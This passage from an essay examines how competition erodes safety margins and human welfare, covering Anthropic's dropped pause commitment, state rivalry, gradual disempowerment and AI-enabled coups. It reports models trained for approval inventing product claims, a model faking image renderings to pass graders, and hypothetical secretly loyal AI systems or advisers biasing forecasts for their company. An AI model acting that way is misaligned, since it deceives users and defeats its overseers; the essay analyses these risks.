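The other measures, populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts, rose for both models. In all, nine of the ten measures got worse. In one advertisement for a watch case, the version from before training did not mention the material. The version from after training described "soft and flexible silicone", which was not in the product description.

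Nobody had rewarded the models for lying, and they had instructions to stay truthful. Some false claims were apparently a side effect of training the models to say what the audience liked, much as the loss of art was a side effect of competition among Alexander's rats. If every seller trained its model this way, the gains in sales would presumably cancel out, but the additional false claims would remain.

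The most alarming figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Qwen's advertisements became less accurate with almost no gain in sales, while Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so a better pitch does not always require false claims. Real people chose the trained Llama's advertisements in 520 of 925 comparisons, but this test covered only sales and did not show that the false claims caused the preference. The experiment is good evidence that training for approval can make models less honest as a side effect. It does not show how often this happens in commercial systems, whose developers can test for it before release.

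### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, had promised to keep some slack whatever its rivals did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready.

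*Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on February 17 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had admitted the company struggles to balance safety with profits. A week later, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the commitment to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

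In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) says that the old policy had worked in some respects. It had led the company to develop better safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had soon adopted broadly similar frameworks. But the levels were hard to apply. Claude could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that it was high. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had found that the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, was not currently possible.

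Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues mainly that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges there that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. So the company gave up the commitment because of competition it expected.

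Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it has moved protection against theft by states into the second group. In return, it promises a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. It also says it will try to match a competitor's safeguards if they are better and cost about the same. So far the company has removed no existing safeguards, but it has given up a promise to use slack in future. Nobody outside the company can say how much time it would have spent pausing.

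The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, makes a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, though he grants that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. The old version also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous capability level, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

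Critics reply that a commitment is worth little if the company drops it when keeping it hurts the company. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said he never had any faith in the policy. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of Mowshowitz's post asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand.

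Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think an honest statement of what the company will do is better than a promise it would not keep. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments because it would have cost the company a great deal. A report in which the company admits high risk but justifies a release will be a weaker warning. They add that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation than it has. Eleven other companies have published similar frameworks since 2023, and Williams and Freund worry that some will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own commitments without adding comparable reports.

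## How rivalry between states shapes what their people keep

Governments also have rivals, and a state that falls behind can lose territory, trade or its independence, so its rulers have a reason to turn as much output as they can into soldiers, ships and factories. But they can sometimes gain strength by leaving ordinary people more than the bare minimum, because people who keep more of what they produce may also produce more.

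Levine and Modica argue in *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies* that when societies expand through conflict, the institutions that yield the most "free resources" tend to prevail in the long run. Free resources are the output left after covering subsistence, incentives to work, and other claims such as transfers and elite consumption. This changes Malthus's story of a crowded island whose population grows until it eats its entire harvest. Such a population can't feed an army, so it may lose to a smaller neighbour with food to spare.

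In the invented example below, rivalry favours harsh rule in one economy and generous rule in another.

| Economy | Rule | Each worker produces | Each worker keeps | Free resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Harsh | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Farming | Generous | 110 | 60 | 50 |
| Industrial | Harsh | 150 | 40 | 110 |
| Industrial | Generous | 400 | 200 | 200 |

In the farming economy, the generous ruler leaves each worker 20 more than the harsh ruler does but gets only 10 more in output, so the harsh ruler can field a bigger army. In the industrial economy, the generous ruler leaves each worker 160 more, some of it as schooling, and gets 250 more in output. Leaving people more helps a ruler compete with rival states as long as each extra unit raises output by more than one unit.

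A ruler's luxuries also weaken a state against its rivals. If the court of the harsh farming state consumes 20 of its 60, the generous state next door becomes stronger. Even a powerful state may have no slack, because it may have to spend all its free resources on keeping up with its neighbours.

### How a new technology can favour harsher states

In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that a useful technology can make people worse off through this kind of selection. "Anarchy" here means that no authority stands above states.

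In *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, Schaeffer (2025) recorded the main steps of the argument MacInnes presented. How a society organises itself affects both how well its people live and how well it competes. Over time, rivalry therefore selects among forms of society, and the survivors need not be the best ones to live in.

The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI and power, explains the argument with diagrams adapted from the article. They show every society feasible at a given level of technology, each with its own level of welfare and competitiveness. Only the more competitive societies survive conflict with other states. A new technology makes more societies feasible, including some that are better to live in than any before. But it may also allow a harsh society that is more competitive than any before, which raises how competitive all the others must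 be to survive.

Suppose a society needs at least three quarters of the strength of its strongest rival to survive. At first the strongest feasible form is a league of towns, with a strength of 8 and a welfare of 6. A new metal then makes two more forms feasible: a richer league, with a strength of 9 and a welfare of 8, and a palace state, with a strength of 14 and a welfare of 3. If nobody builds a palace state, people can adopt the richer league and live better. Once somebody builds one, the other societies need a strength of 10.5 to survive. Neither league is that strong, so only palace states survive and welfare falls to 3.

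Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. The logic is hard to fault, because the conclusion applies only under "sufficiently competitive conditions". The argument needs evidence about how often rivalry is that intense and how often a new technology gives the harsh state the advantage.

In one of its historical examples, the article links bronze to the centralisation of power. A plausible reason is that bronze is mostly copper and tin, which rarely occur near each other, so a ruler who controlled the trade routes could arm his own followers and keep weapons from everyone else.

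Bowles and Fochesato, however, date lasting inequality of wealth to the Late Neolithic, before bronze weapons were common. They attribute it to new farming technologies, which made material wealth more valuable relative to labour, and to the concentration of elite power in proto-states. Bronze and centralised rule also did not always occur together. The cities of the Indus valley used bronze for centuries, yet archaeologists have found no clear palaces or royal tombs there. Teotihuacan, in Mexico, became a powerful state without bronze. Bronze probably strengthened rulers who already had power, but the example is weak evidence that harsh states used it to defeat freer ones.

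Farming is a better example of the effect of competition. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that competitive pressure brought about agriculture without anyone choosing it. Farming could feed more people from the same land than foraging, so farmers could outnumber foragers even if each farmer ate worse. But people farmed for thousands of years before the lasting inequality that Bowles and Fochesato describe, so agriculture alone did not produce harsh states.

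### Value erosion and the loss of choice

Dafoe (2020) had already described a broader category, value erosion, in *AI Governance*. He argues that competition can erode anything people value if preserving it hurts competitive performance, as preserving safety can in a race between AI developers. *Anarchy as Architect* covers the case where the competitors are states and the value is their people's welfare. In Dafoe's account, the competitors can also be companies or autonomous AI systems, and in the long run the winners may lock in bad values.

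Dafoe gives privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly as contemporary examples of values that global economic competition could be eroding. A government might, for instance, tolerate a monopoly at home because the company competes well abroad. He offers no measurements, and some evidence points the other way. Public social spending in rich countries rose from about 15% of national income in 1980 to more than 20% in recent years, while trade between them grew.

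Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that technology "merely opens the door" and that military and economic competition "forces us through". A group can ignore a new technology as long as its neighbours do. Once one group gains an advantage from it, the others must adopt it or risk losing their resources.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. They kept the samurai at the top of society, limited contact with foreigners and brought gunmaking under central control. Japanese weapons fell far behind, though Dafoe overstates this when he says that Japan lost the technology altogether, since gunsmiths stayed in business and farmers used muskets to scare off wild animals. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demanded that Japan open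 up to trade and said he would return with more ships. Within 15 years the shogunate had fallen, and by 1905 Japan had modernised enough to defeat Russia in a war.

The sea had protected Japan, giving it the slack to neglect its weapons for longer than a country on the Asian steppe could have. The case is good evidence that stronger rivals can take that choice away from a society. How the change affected what people kept is less clear. The new government ended the samurai's stipends, introduced conscription and made schooling compulsory. Some peasants rioted against the draft and burned down schools, though their grandchildren benefited from learning to read.

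Ordinary costs can restrict choice too. Dafoe cites the historian Thomas Hughes on Britain's local power stations, which suited the country's preference for local government but became too expensive to keep separate. Parliament ordered a national grid in 1926, so cost was a pressure well before the Second World War, when Dafoe says the change came.

### When states needed their people

The computer scientist David Duvenaud argues that rivalry had the opposite effect in the industrial era. He says countries that extended schooling and political rights became richer and stronger in war, which gave their rivals a reason to do the same. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for 200 or 300 years "because they've needed us". People who work also have to move around and run their own affairs without constantly asking for permission, so governments have a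 reason to allow some freedom. Duvenaud expects this to change if AI can take over production and fighting.

The economist Anton Korinek gives a similar history in the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*. For most of history, land was the scarce resource and people were disposable. The Industrial Revolution made labour the bottleneck. This corresponds to moving from the farming economy in the example above to the industrial one, where a ruler gains more by letting workers keep more.

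British politicians sometimes gave this reason openly. When W. E. Forster introduced the bill for a national system of elementary schools in 1870, he told Parliament that Britain had to make up for its small population by developing the mind of each individual. During the Boer War of 1899–1902, the army turned away many volunteers as physically unfit. The resulting alarm helped bring about school meals in 1906 and school medical inspections in 1907.

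People who already hold power do not always capture new wealth. Duvenaud points out that the English aristocracy owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the gains from industry. Kings who once had absolute power also became figureheads.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2017), in *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, suggest another way strong citizens can make a strong state. In their model, the ruler and civil society can each invest in power. If they are closely matched, both keep investing, and the state becomes more capable than a despotic one. If one side is far ahead, the other has less reason to invest, as when one firm has a large head start in a contest for a monopoly. A despot without domestic opponents can therefore stay in charge while the state stagnates. RAND, an American research institute, similarly argues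 that some great powers fall behind because their institutions and social contract no longer suit the period, even if they could keep up in technology.

International rivalry also seems to spread technology faster. *Technological Change and the International System* (2021) finds that, over two centuries, countries adopted new technologies sooner when power was divided among more states. It argues that this is because leaders who fear their rivals are more willing to pass policies that speed adoption. However, there is only one international system, so even two centuries contain few independent changes in how power is divided. Faster adoption also doesn't necessarily improve people's lives, because states can use technologies such as railways to move troops as well as food.

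There is stronger evidence that rivalry spread education than that it spread the vote. Prussia made schooling compulsory in the eighteenth century under an absolute monarch. The Soviet Union taught almost all its people to read and did most of the fighting that defeated Nazi Germany's army, without holding free elections. In 1893, New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections, although it was very far from any hostile great power.

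The democracies' victory in 1945 helped democracy spread. The victors oversaw new democratic constitutions in West Germany and Japan, and other countries had reason to imitate the richest states. But that doesn't mean a state needs democracy to compete, since it may be able to get the literate soldiers and engineers it needs without letting them vote the government out.

### How often states fail

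Selection works only if unfit states disappear or change. Conquest was once common, and about half of the states that existed in 1816 are gone, but conquest has eliminated very few since 1945. North Vietnam absorbed the South in the mid-1970s, but Iraq held Kuwait for only about seven months in 1990 and 1991. Most other states that disappeared in this period broke up or merged, as the Soviet Union and East Germany did. The United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, mainly because colonies became independent. Even Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people and no army, remains independent.

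A state no longer has to be big or efficient to survive, so the model in *Anarchy as Architect* describes the present less well than the ancient world. Even in earlier periods, the pattern is messier than we would expect from selection. *Historical Government* (Heldring 2025) finds that government went through much innovation and frequent collapse rather than evolving steadily toward its modern form.

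Selection could still be happening slowly, as in the model of savers and spenders, and 80 years is a short time in the history of states. The absence of conquest also depends partly on alliances and on the restraint of the strongest countries. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that large wars for territory have not ended.

Dafoe agrees that military competition has weakened a great deal, but he argues that leaders respond to the threat of defeat without waiting to be defeated. He compares them to aircraft engineers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel rather than by crashing a plane. Claims about national security still influence domestic politics, even in a country as safe as Britain.

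This kind of pressure is less reliable than actual selection. An engineer can check wind tunnel results against real flights, but a country may go decades without learning whether a sacrifice was necessary. A leader who wants more power can exaggerate a threat and take resources or freedoms from the public in the name of defence, and the claim may never be tested.

### Urgent threats and distant ones

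How soon a state expects to fight affects what its people keep. Suppose schooling a child costs a state $5,000 now and brings in an extra $500 a year in taxes for 40 years, starting ten years from now. If a neighbour has a 1% chance of conquering the state each year, the schooling is worth about $15,000 to the state on average, ignoring interest. If the chance is 10%, the schooling is worth only about $1,700, and the state does better to buy weapons. Rivalry can therefore push a government to invest in its people when the threat is distant and to cut that investment when the threat is urgent.

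European governments now face a version of this choice. In June 2025, NATO members agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5% of national income by 2035. Hemerijck and Schelkle (2026) advise against using welfare money to fund the military over the long term, and want welfare policy to protect productive capacity instead. That makes sense if Europe has time for the investment to produce results, but a government that expects an attack within a few years has less reason to wait for them.

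The number of rival states may also matter. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a reply to MacInnes by Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Patell used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition can preserve citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when there are only two states. The world has nearly 200 states, so this exception is narrow, though it might apply when two great powers dominate.

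According to Assadi, a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defenders could in principle stop competitive pressure altogether. Any of them would leave a state with more slack, but its rulers would still decide who got it. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, helped by a regional defence treaty, and has since spent heavily on schools and health care. North Korea's nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely, yet its government keeps one of the world's largest armies and leaves much of its population short of food.

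## What changes when AI can replace human labour

Firms and governments leave ordinary people some slack partly because they need those people. A firm that pays too little loses its staff, and a state that treats people badly enough loses taxpayers, recruits and public consent. AI that could do the work, generate the tax revenue and protect the rulers would weaken this pressure. Laws, habits and property would still protect people's share, but those in charge would have one less reason to respect it.

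The invented industrial economy from the discussion of rival states gives a rough idea of how much labour AI would have to replace before a ruler lost the incentive to be generous to workers. In that economy, a ruler who left each worker 160 more got 250 more in output. Suppose AI can supply part of that extra output however the ruler treats the workers. Once it supplies more than 36%, generosity brings in less than the 160 the ruler gives up, so the incentive can disappear long before AI has replaced every worker.

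### The economy

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think the economy, the state and culture serve people tolerably well for two reasons. First, people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, all three depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second reason matters more, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

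American consumers account for about 70% of national spending, and most of them get that money from wages. A café sells coffee at a price its customers can afford because they have jobs. If AI does those jobs, the money goes elsewhere and businesses have less reason to make what workers want.

Several pressures push firms to replace workers with AI. Software costs little to copy and can run all night, and employers don't have to pay it a minimum wage, meet safety standards for it or make social security contributions. Expectations add to the pressure. A student who expects AI to do the accounts has less reason to study accounting, which leaves fewer accountants and gives firms another reason to automate.

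Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, imagine how AI would replace workers inside a large company. In 2030 the company can buy a system that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year. It starts by hiring fewer juniors, which upsets none of its current staff, and delays layoffs until a recession or a bad quarter. Better systems then take over management, and a few boards eventually decide they don't need a chief executive. Drago and Laine concede that regulation, unions and distrust could slow this process, and they call the last step their most speculative.

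A firm that stops hiring juniors also stops training its future experts. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes the result as a debt, because the firm saves money now but later has nobody who knows how to fix things when they break. Trained people are a buffer that a whole industry shares, like spare mask-making machines. If AI learns to do the repairs as well, the industry may never need that buffer, but the people who would have had those skills will still have lost their bargaining power.

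Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people get richer while their share of the economy shrinks, so they have less and less say in what it produces. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Before costs, a hectare might yield $2,000 of wheat a year or $40,000 of solar electricity. This difference doesn't threaten the food supply today, because a small part of the world's land can supply the electricity the world wants. It could become a threat if AI's demand for power kept growing and nobody protected farmland.

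### The state

A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies gains more by looking after them than by keeping workers healthy and well trained. Governments also depend on their people to serve as soldiers, police officers and officials. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse orders, and officials use their judgement when a rule would produce a cruel result. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate much of this work because machines are cheaper and more obedient, and because rival states will do the same.

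Elections could continue as AI replaces human labour. But politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, until the law became too complicated for citizens to use without an AI of their own. Protests would be less effective against a government that could predict them and didn't need the protesters' labour. Schooling seems to have spread more because states needed their people than because people could vote, so school budgets may be at risk sooner than elections.

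### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of beliefs, songs and customs that spread from person to person and compete with one another. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them, which has limited how harmful ideologies can be. That limit would weaken with AI systems, because they can write, recommend and repeat ideas without being harmed by them.

A small example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out something similar in other companies' systems. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because models can easily reproduce it.

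*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, proposes an earlier stage in which people lose out to human-AI teams rather than to AI alone. If a writer with an AI assistant works faster but produces work that reflects their own values less well, they still get the commission. Values would then erode as Alexander described, while a person was still nominally doing the job.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the whole process starts with culture, because people get from it the values they use to govern everything else. It cites the effect of social media algorithms on politics as evidence, but experiments around the 2020 American election cast doubt on that effect. Researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and found no measurable change in how polarised they were.

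### How pressure in one spreads to the others

Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can spend some of that profit on lobbying for looser rules and on advertising that makes replacement seem normal. If that works, they make more profit. The tobacco industry tried to influence both governments and public attitudes for decades.

An attempt to fix one system can make people more dependent on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy things, but they now rely on the government for money, and it no longer needs their taxes. They also can't strike against its policies, as workers can. Their income is safe only as long as the government stays responsive to them, which it now has less reason to do. Similarly, a government that polices AI-made propaganda gains influence over what voters hear about the government.

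In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson asks why the three systems wouldn't support each other instead, given that they start in decent shape. Kulveit and colleagues argue that all three face the same incentive to replace people at about the same time, so none stays stable enough to help repair the others. This spread from one system to another is plausible, but they don't estimate how strong the links are, and nobody has measured it.

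### Where the comparison with oil states holds

Drago and Laine compare AI with oil. A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource. Its rulers have a financial incentive to provide the workers and roads needed to get oil to port, but not to improve primary schools, which would bring them no extra revenue. The "intelligence curse" is the same incentive when AI supplies the income. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

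However, oil states differ widely in how well their citizens live. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and autocrats ruled both. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute Oman's generosity to its rulers' fear of revolt. The sultan spent his first years in power fighting a rebellion in the south. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also uses the oil analogy, but wrongly says that most citizens of Oman and Saudi Arabia live in "abject poverty".

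Norway did better still, with an oil fund that holds more than $300,000 per citizen. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and a study that Drago and Laine cite found that countries with fairly strong democracies escaped the political damage that oil did elsewhere. That is encouraging for the United States and Europe. But oil never replaced Norwegian workers, most of whom have jobs in other industries and pay taxes, so we can't conclude from Norway that a democracy would survive if its citizens' work became worthless.

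The analogy with oil states holds best for revenue. In both cases, a few organisations control a source of income that needs large investments but few workers and can fund a government. The analogy is weaker for the rest of the economy, because oil states sell to foreigners who earn wages, and there would be no such buyers if AI eliminated wages everywhere. Drago and Laine answer that the economy would produce what people and organisations that still had money wanted. Chip makers would sell to data centres, arms makers would sell to states, and somebody might colonise Mars.

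AI might also be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need human soldiers. Drago and Laine doubt that the Omani route would work against a government with AI surveillance and drones, since such a government would have little reason to fear a revolt. Their example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weaker evidence for the resource curse than it seems, because the country's $24 trillion of minerals are still in the ground, earning nothing, and decades of war would have made it poor anyway.

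### Taking power on purpose

Although none of this requires anyone to want power, a small group that did want it could use AI to get it. Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* (80,000 Hours) that large undertakings have always needed large numbers of people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who wants to do something on that scale has to persuade all those people that it is at least acceptable, but someone with an AI workforce wouldn't have to.

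*AI-enabled coups* notes that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The special forces they had counted on to storm the Russian parliament building refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Machines loyal to the plotters would presumably have stormed the building.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes three dangers. A head of state could have military and government systems built to obey him personally. The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to him or her in a way that inspectors miss, and these systems might help build their successors. Or a few people could keep the best systems for planning, weapons design and hacking to themselves. Hadshar adds that a coup may need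 only a small force. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed in barracks.

A slower way to gain power is through wealth. No company today earns as much as 1% of world output. Suppose one reaches 1% and then doubles its output every year while everyone else grows by 3%. It would match the rest of the world in about seven years and produce 99% of world output in about fourteen. It would have to keep its monopoly throughout, and its customers would have to gain very little from what they bought.

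Hadshar also describes how such a group might keep people from noticing. In an invented scenario, a company called Apex supplies the AI advisers to the council that oversees it. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, these advisers forecast economic collapse, and the proposal fails. The forecasts favour Apex in ways that weaker AI models can't detect.

No one has tried any of this, so the only evidence is arguments and past coups that used people. The risk depends on armies handing real force to AI systems, or on one group getting far ahead. No group is far ahead among released models. The top two on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, which Hong (2026) compares in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, come from rival companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The race that takes time away from safety may therefore also give some protection against a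 single winner. Hadshar's other reason for hope is that most people with power would lose out if somebody else took everything.

### How far replacement has gone

The Remote Labor Index is the most direct test of whether AI can do paid work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as product designs, animations and data analyses. The projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 on average, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and count the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

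When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 the top score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 put it at 41.3%.

A client would care how much one usable result costs. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that in July the evaluators let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. The last column of the table assumes that every attempt by every model costs $150 and the client throws the failures away.

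| Date | Best agent | Done to a professional standard | Cost per usable project |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | $6,000 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $949 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $363 |

On these assumptions, AI cost more than the $600 professional in July and less in November. The real costs will differ, and a person also has to check the work because AI can't yet do so. In July, automated graders overstated one model's success nearly threefold, and that model had submitted faked images as renderings of a 3D design. If a person spends $50 worth of time checking each attempt, the November figure rises to $484.

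*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models why crossing such a threshold could matter. A firm that uses both people and AI can reduce its human share gradually. But if some firms use only people and others use only machines, a small improvement in AI can drive all the human-only firms out of business at once. Unemployment might therefore rise slowly for a while and then jump.

Unlike many jobs, a freelance project has a brief and an end date. Hong tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

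Employment figures don't yet show mass replacement. The newsletter *Show me the money* reports that employers blamed AI for 40% of job cuts in May 2026, a month in which the American economy added 172,000 jobs. Both numbers are poor guides to how many workers AI is replacing. Employers may blame AI rather than admit that sales are down, and total employment can rise while firms stop hiring juniors, which is where Drago and Laine expect replacement to start.

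The share of income that goes to workers bears more directly on the argument. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60% of American output and say it has been remarkably stable for over a century. But Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for nonfarm businesses show a decline from about 63% in 2000 to about 57% a decade later and about 54% in late 2025. Most of that fall came before chatbots existed, and economists have blamed it on trade, weaker unions, dominant companies and earlier machines. Because workers' share was already falling, it would take a much steeper fall to show that AI was the cause.

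According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), many economists expect new jobs to replace those lost to AI, as new jobs replaced old ones after the Industrial Revolution, while many AI researchers expect rapid mass unemployment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. The past year's results make that assumption look more plausible, at least for clearly specified tasks.

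### Could people live on what they own?

Davidson, who also worked on Forethought's report about coups, accepts that human wages may disappear but argues that somebody will still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition between copies would push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that if AI systems ran companies for human owners, those owners would have no reason to let company assets serve the AI's own aims.

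Investment income can replace wages for people who own enough. A family that lives on $60,000 a year in wages would need $1.2 million in assets to replace them at a 5% return, or $300,000 if an AI boom raised returns to 20%. The poorer half of American households owns about 2.5% of household wealth. Davidson agrees that economic power would become strongly concentrated and disputes only that everyone would lose it, a difference that is small for most people.

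Replying to Davidson, Jan Kulveit argued that even the owners would be less secure than they think. Property rights exist because a state enforces them, even in Britain and the United States, where they look solid. Without wages, people's security would depend entirely on that enforcement. Davidson answered that it already does. Another commenter pointed out that losing wages would still make a difference, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. *Gradual Disempowerment* also cites a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that people whom AI has made redundant could be too weak to defend their property.

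Owning something can also bring income without control. Kulveit noted that Britain still collects customs duties in the King's name, though he has almost no say in how much they are or who spends them. A reader objected that the executions of Charles I and Louis XVI look more like violent takeovers than a gradual loss of power. Shares are a better example. One commenter complained that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading AI companies. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, which would let ordinary investors buy shares, but according to Fortune the filing gives them almost no control.

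Anyone can track how widely ownership spreads by looking at who holds the shares. Oil states offer some evidence on how well courts protect ownership when the owners are no longer useful.

### Would the people in charge see it coming?

Davidson thinks that if owners and rulers had honest AI advisers that shared their goals, they would learn that they were about to lose control and would stop. There aren't many of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and each has a great deal to lose. Davidson puts the chance that everyone loses power despite aligned AI at about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, but makes clear in the notes that this is a guess.

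One reply was that leaders already ignore good advice and appoint bad advisers. In another, a co-author of the paper thinks people may knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting their AI do as it likes afterwards. Each person who accepts puts pressure on the rest to do the same. Kulveit replied that a government's AI adviser might be loyal to the institution and treat the president as a rubber stamp. If it were loyal to the president instead, that would be a step toward dictatorship.

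Davidson also argued the other side, and found it more convincing than expected. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them, so companies may stop selling blunt AI. Two countries may be unable to check each other's systems, because a trustworthy inspector would have to be an AI that the other country had already inspected. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that however fast AI advisers think, people still have to read the advice and institutions still have to meet.

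Researchers can already test some of this by measuring whether models tell users unwelcome truths, whether users then switch to a more agreeable model, and whether officials act on accurate forecasts. It is harder to test in advance whether a few rivals could agree to stop.

### How hard would they have to compete?

Davidson doubts that the pressure to "compete viciously" would be strong enough to make leaders give up their own interests, and asks for concrete cases. The model of savers and spenders supports this doubt. It shows that owners lose little ground to rivals by supporting people if that support is cheap. If the owners of an AI economy that doubles every year spent 1% of their return on keeping everyone comfortable, ruthless rivals who started with 1% of the wealth would still need more than 600 years to catch up.

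The estimate changes if people need something that AI also needs. Setting aside farmland or limiting how fast data centres expand could cost far more than 1%, and much smaller differences could decide a war. An owner may also just prefer to spend the money on something else. Nobody has a figure for this cost, and it is probably the most useful figure still missing.

Voters might force owners to share the income from AI. If wages are 60 out of a total income of 100 today, and AI raises total income to 1,000 but eliminates wages, a 6% tax would replace everything workers used to earn. Redistribution would be cheaper than ever. Drago and Laine argue that governments would fear losing AI companies to countries with lower taxes, and that people without economic power would struggle to get even 6%. Pensioners are a mild counterexample, since they do little paid work but win generous benefits through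 elections. However, they used to work, and their children, who still work, have a reason to support pensions because they expect to need them too.

Some of the disagreements are about values, so better data would not settle them. Davidson thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be an improvement, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build a good life, from disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. A rich and comfortable population that decided nothing would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Whether that would be a disaster, an acceptable trade-off or a relief depends on how much people value having a say for its own sake.

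## Whether other values survive competition among AI systems

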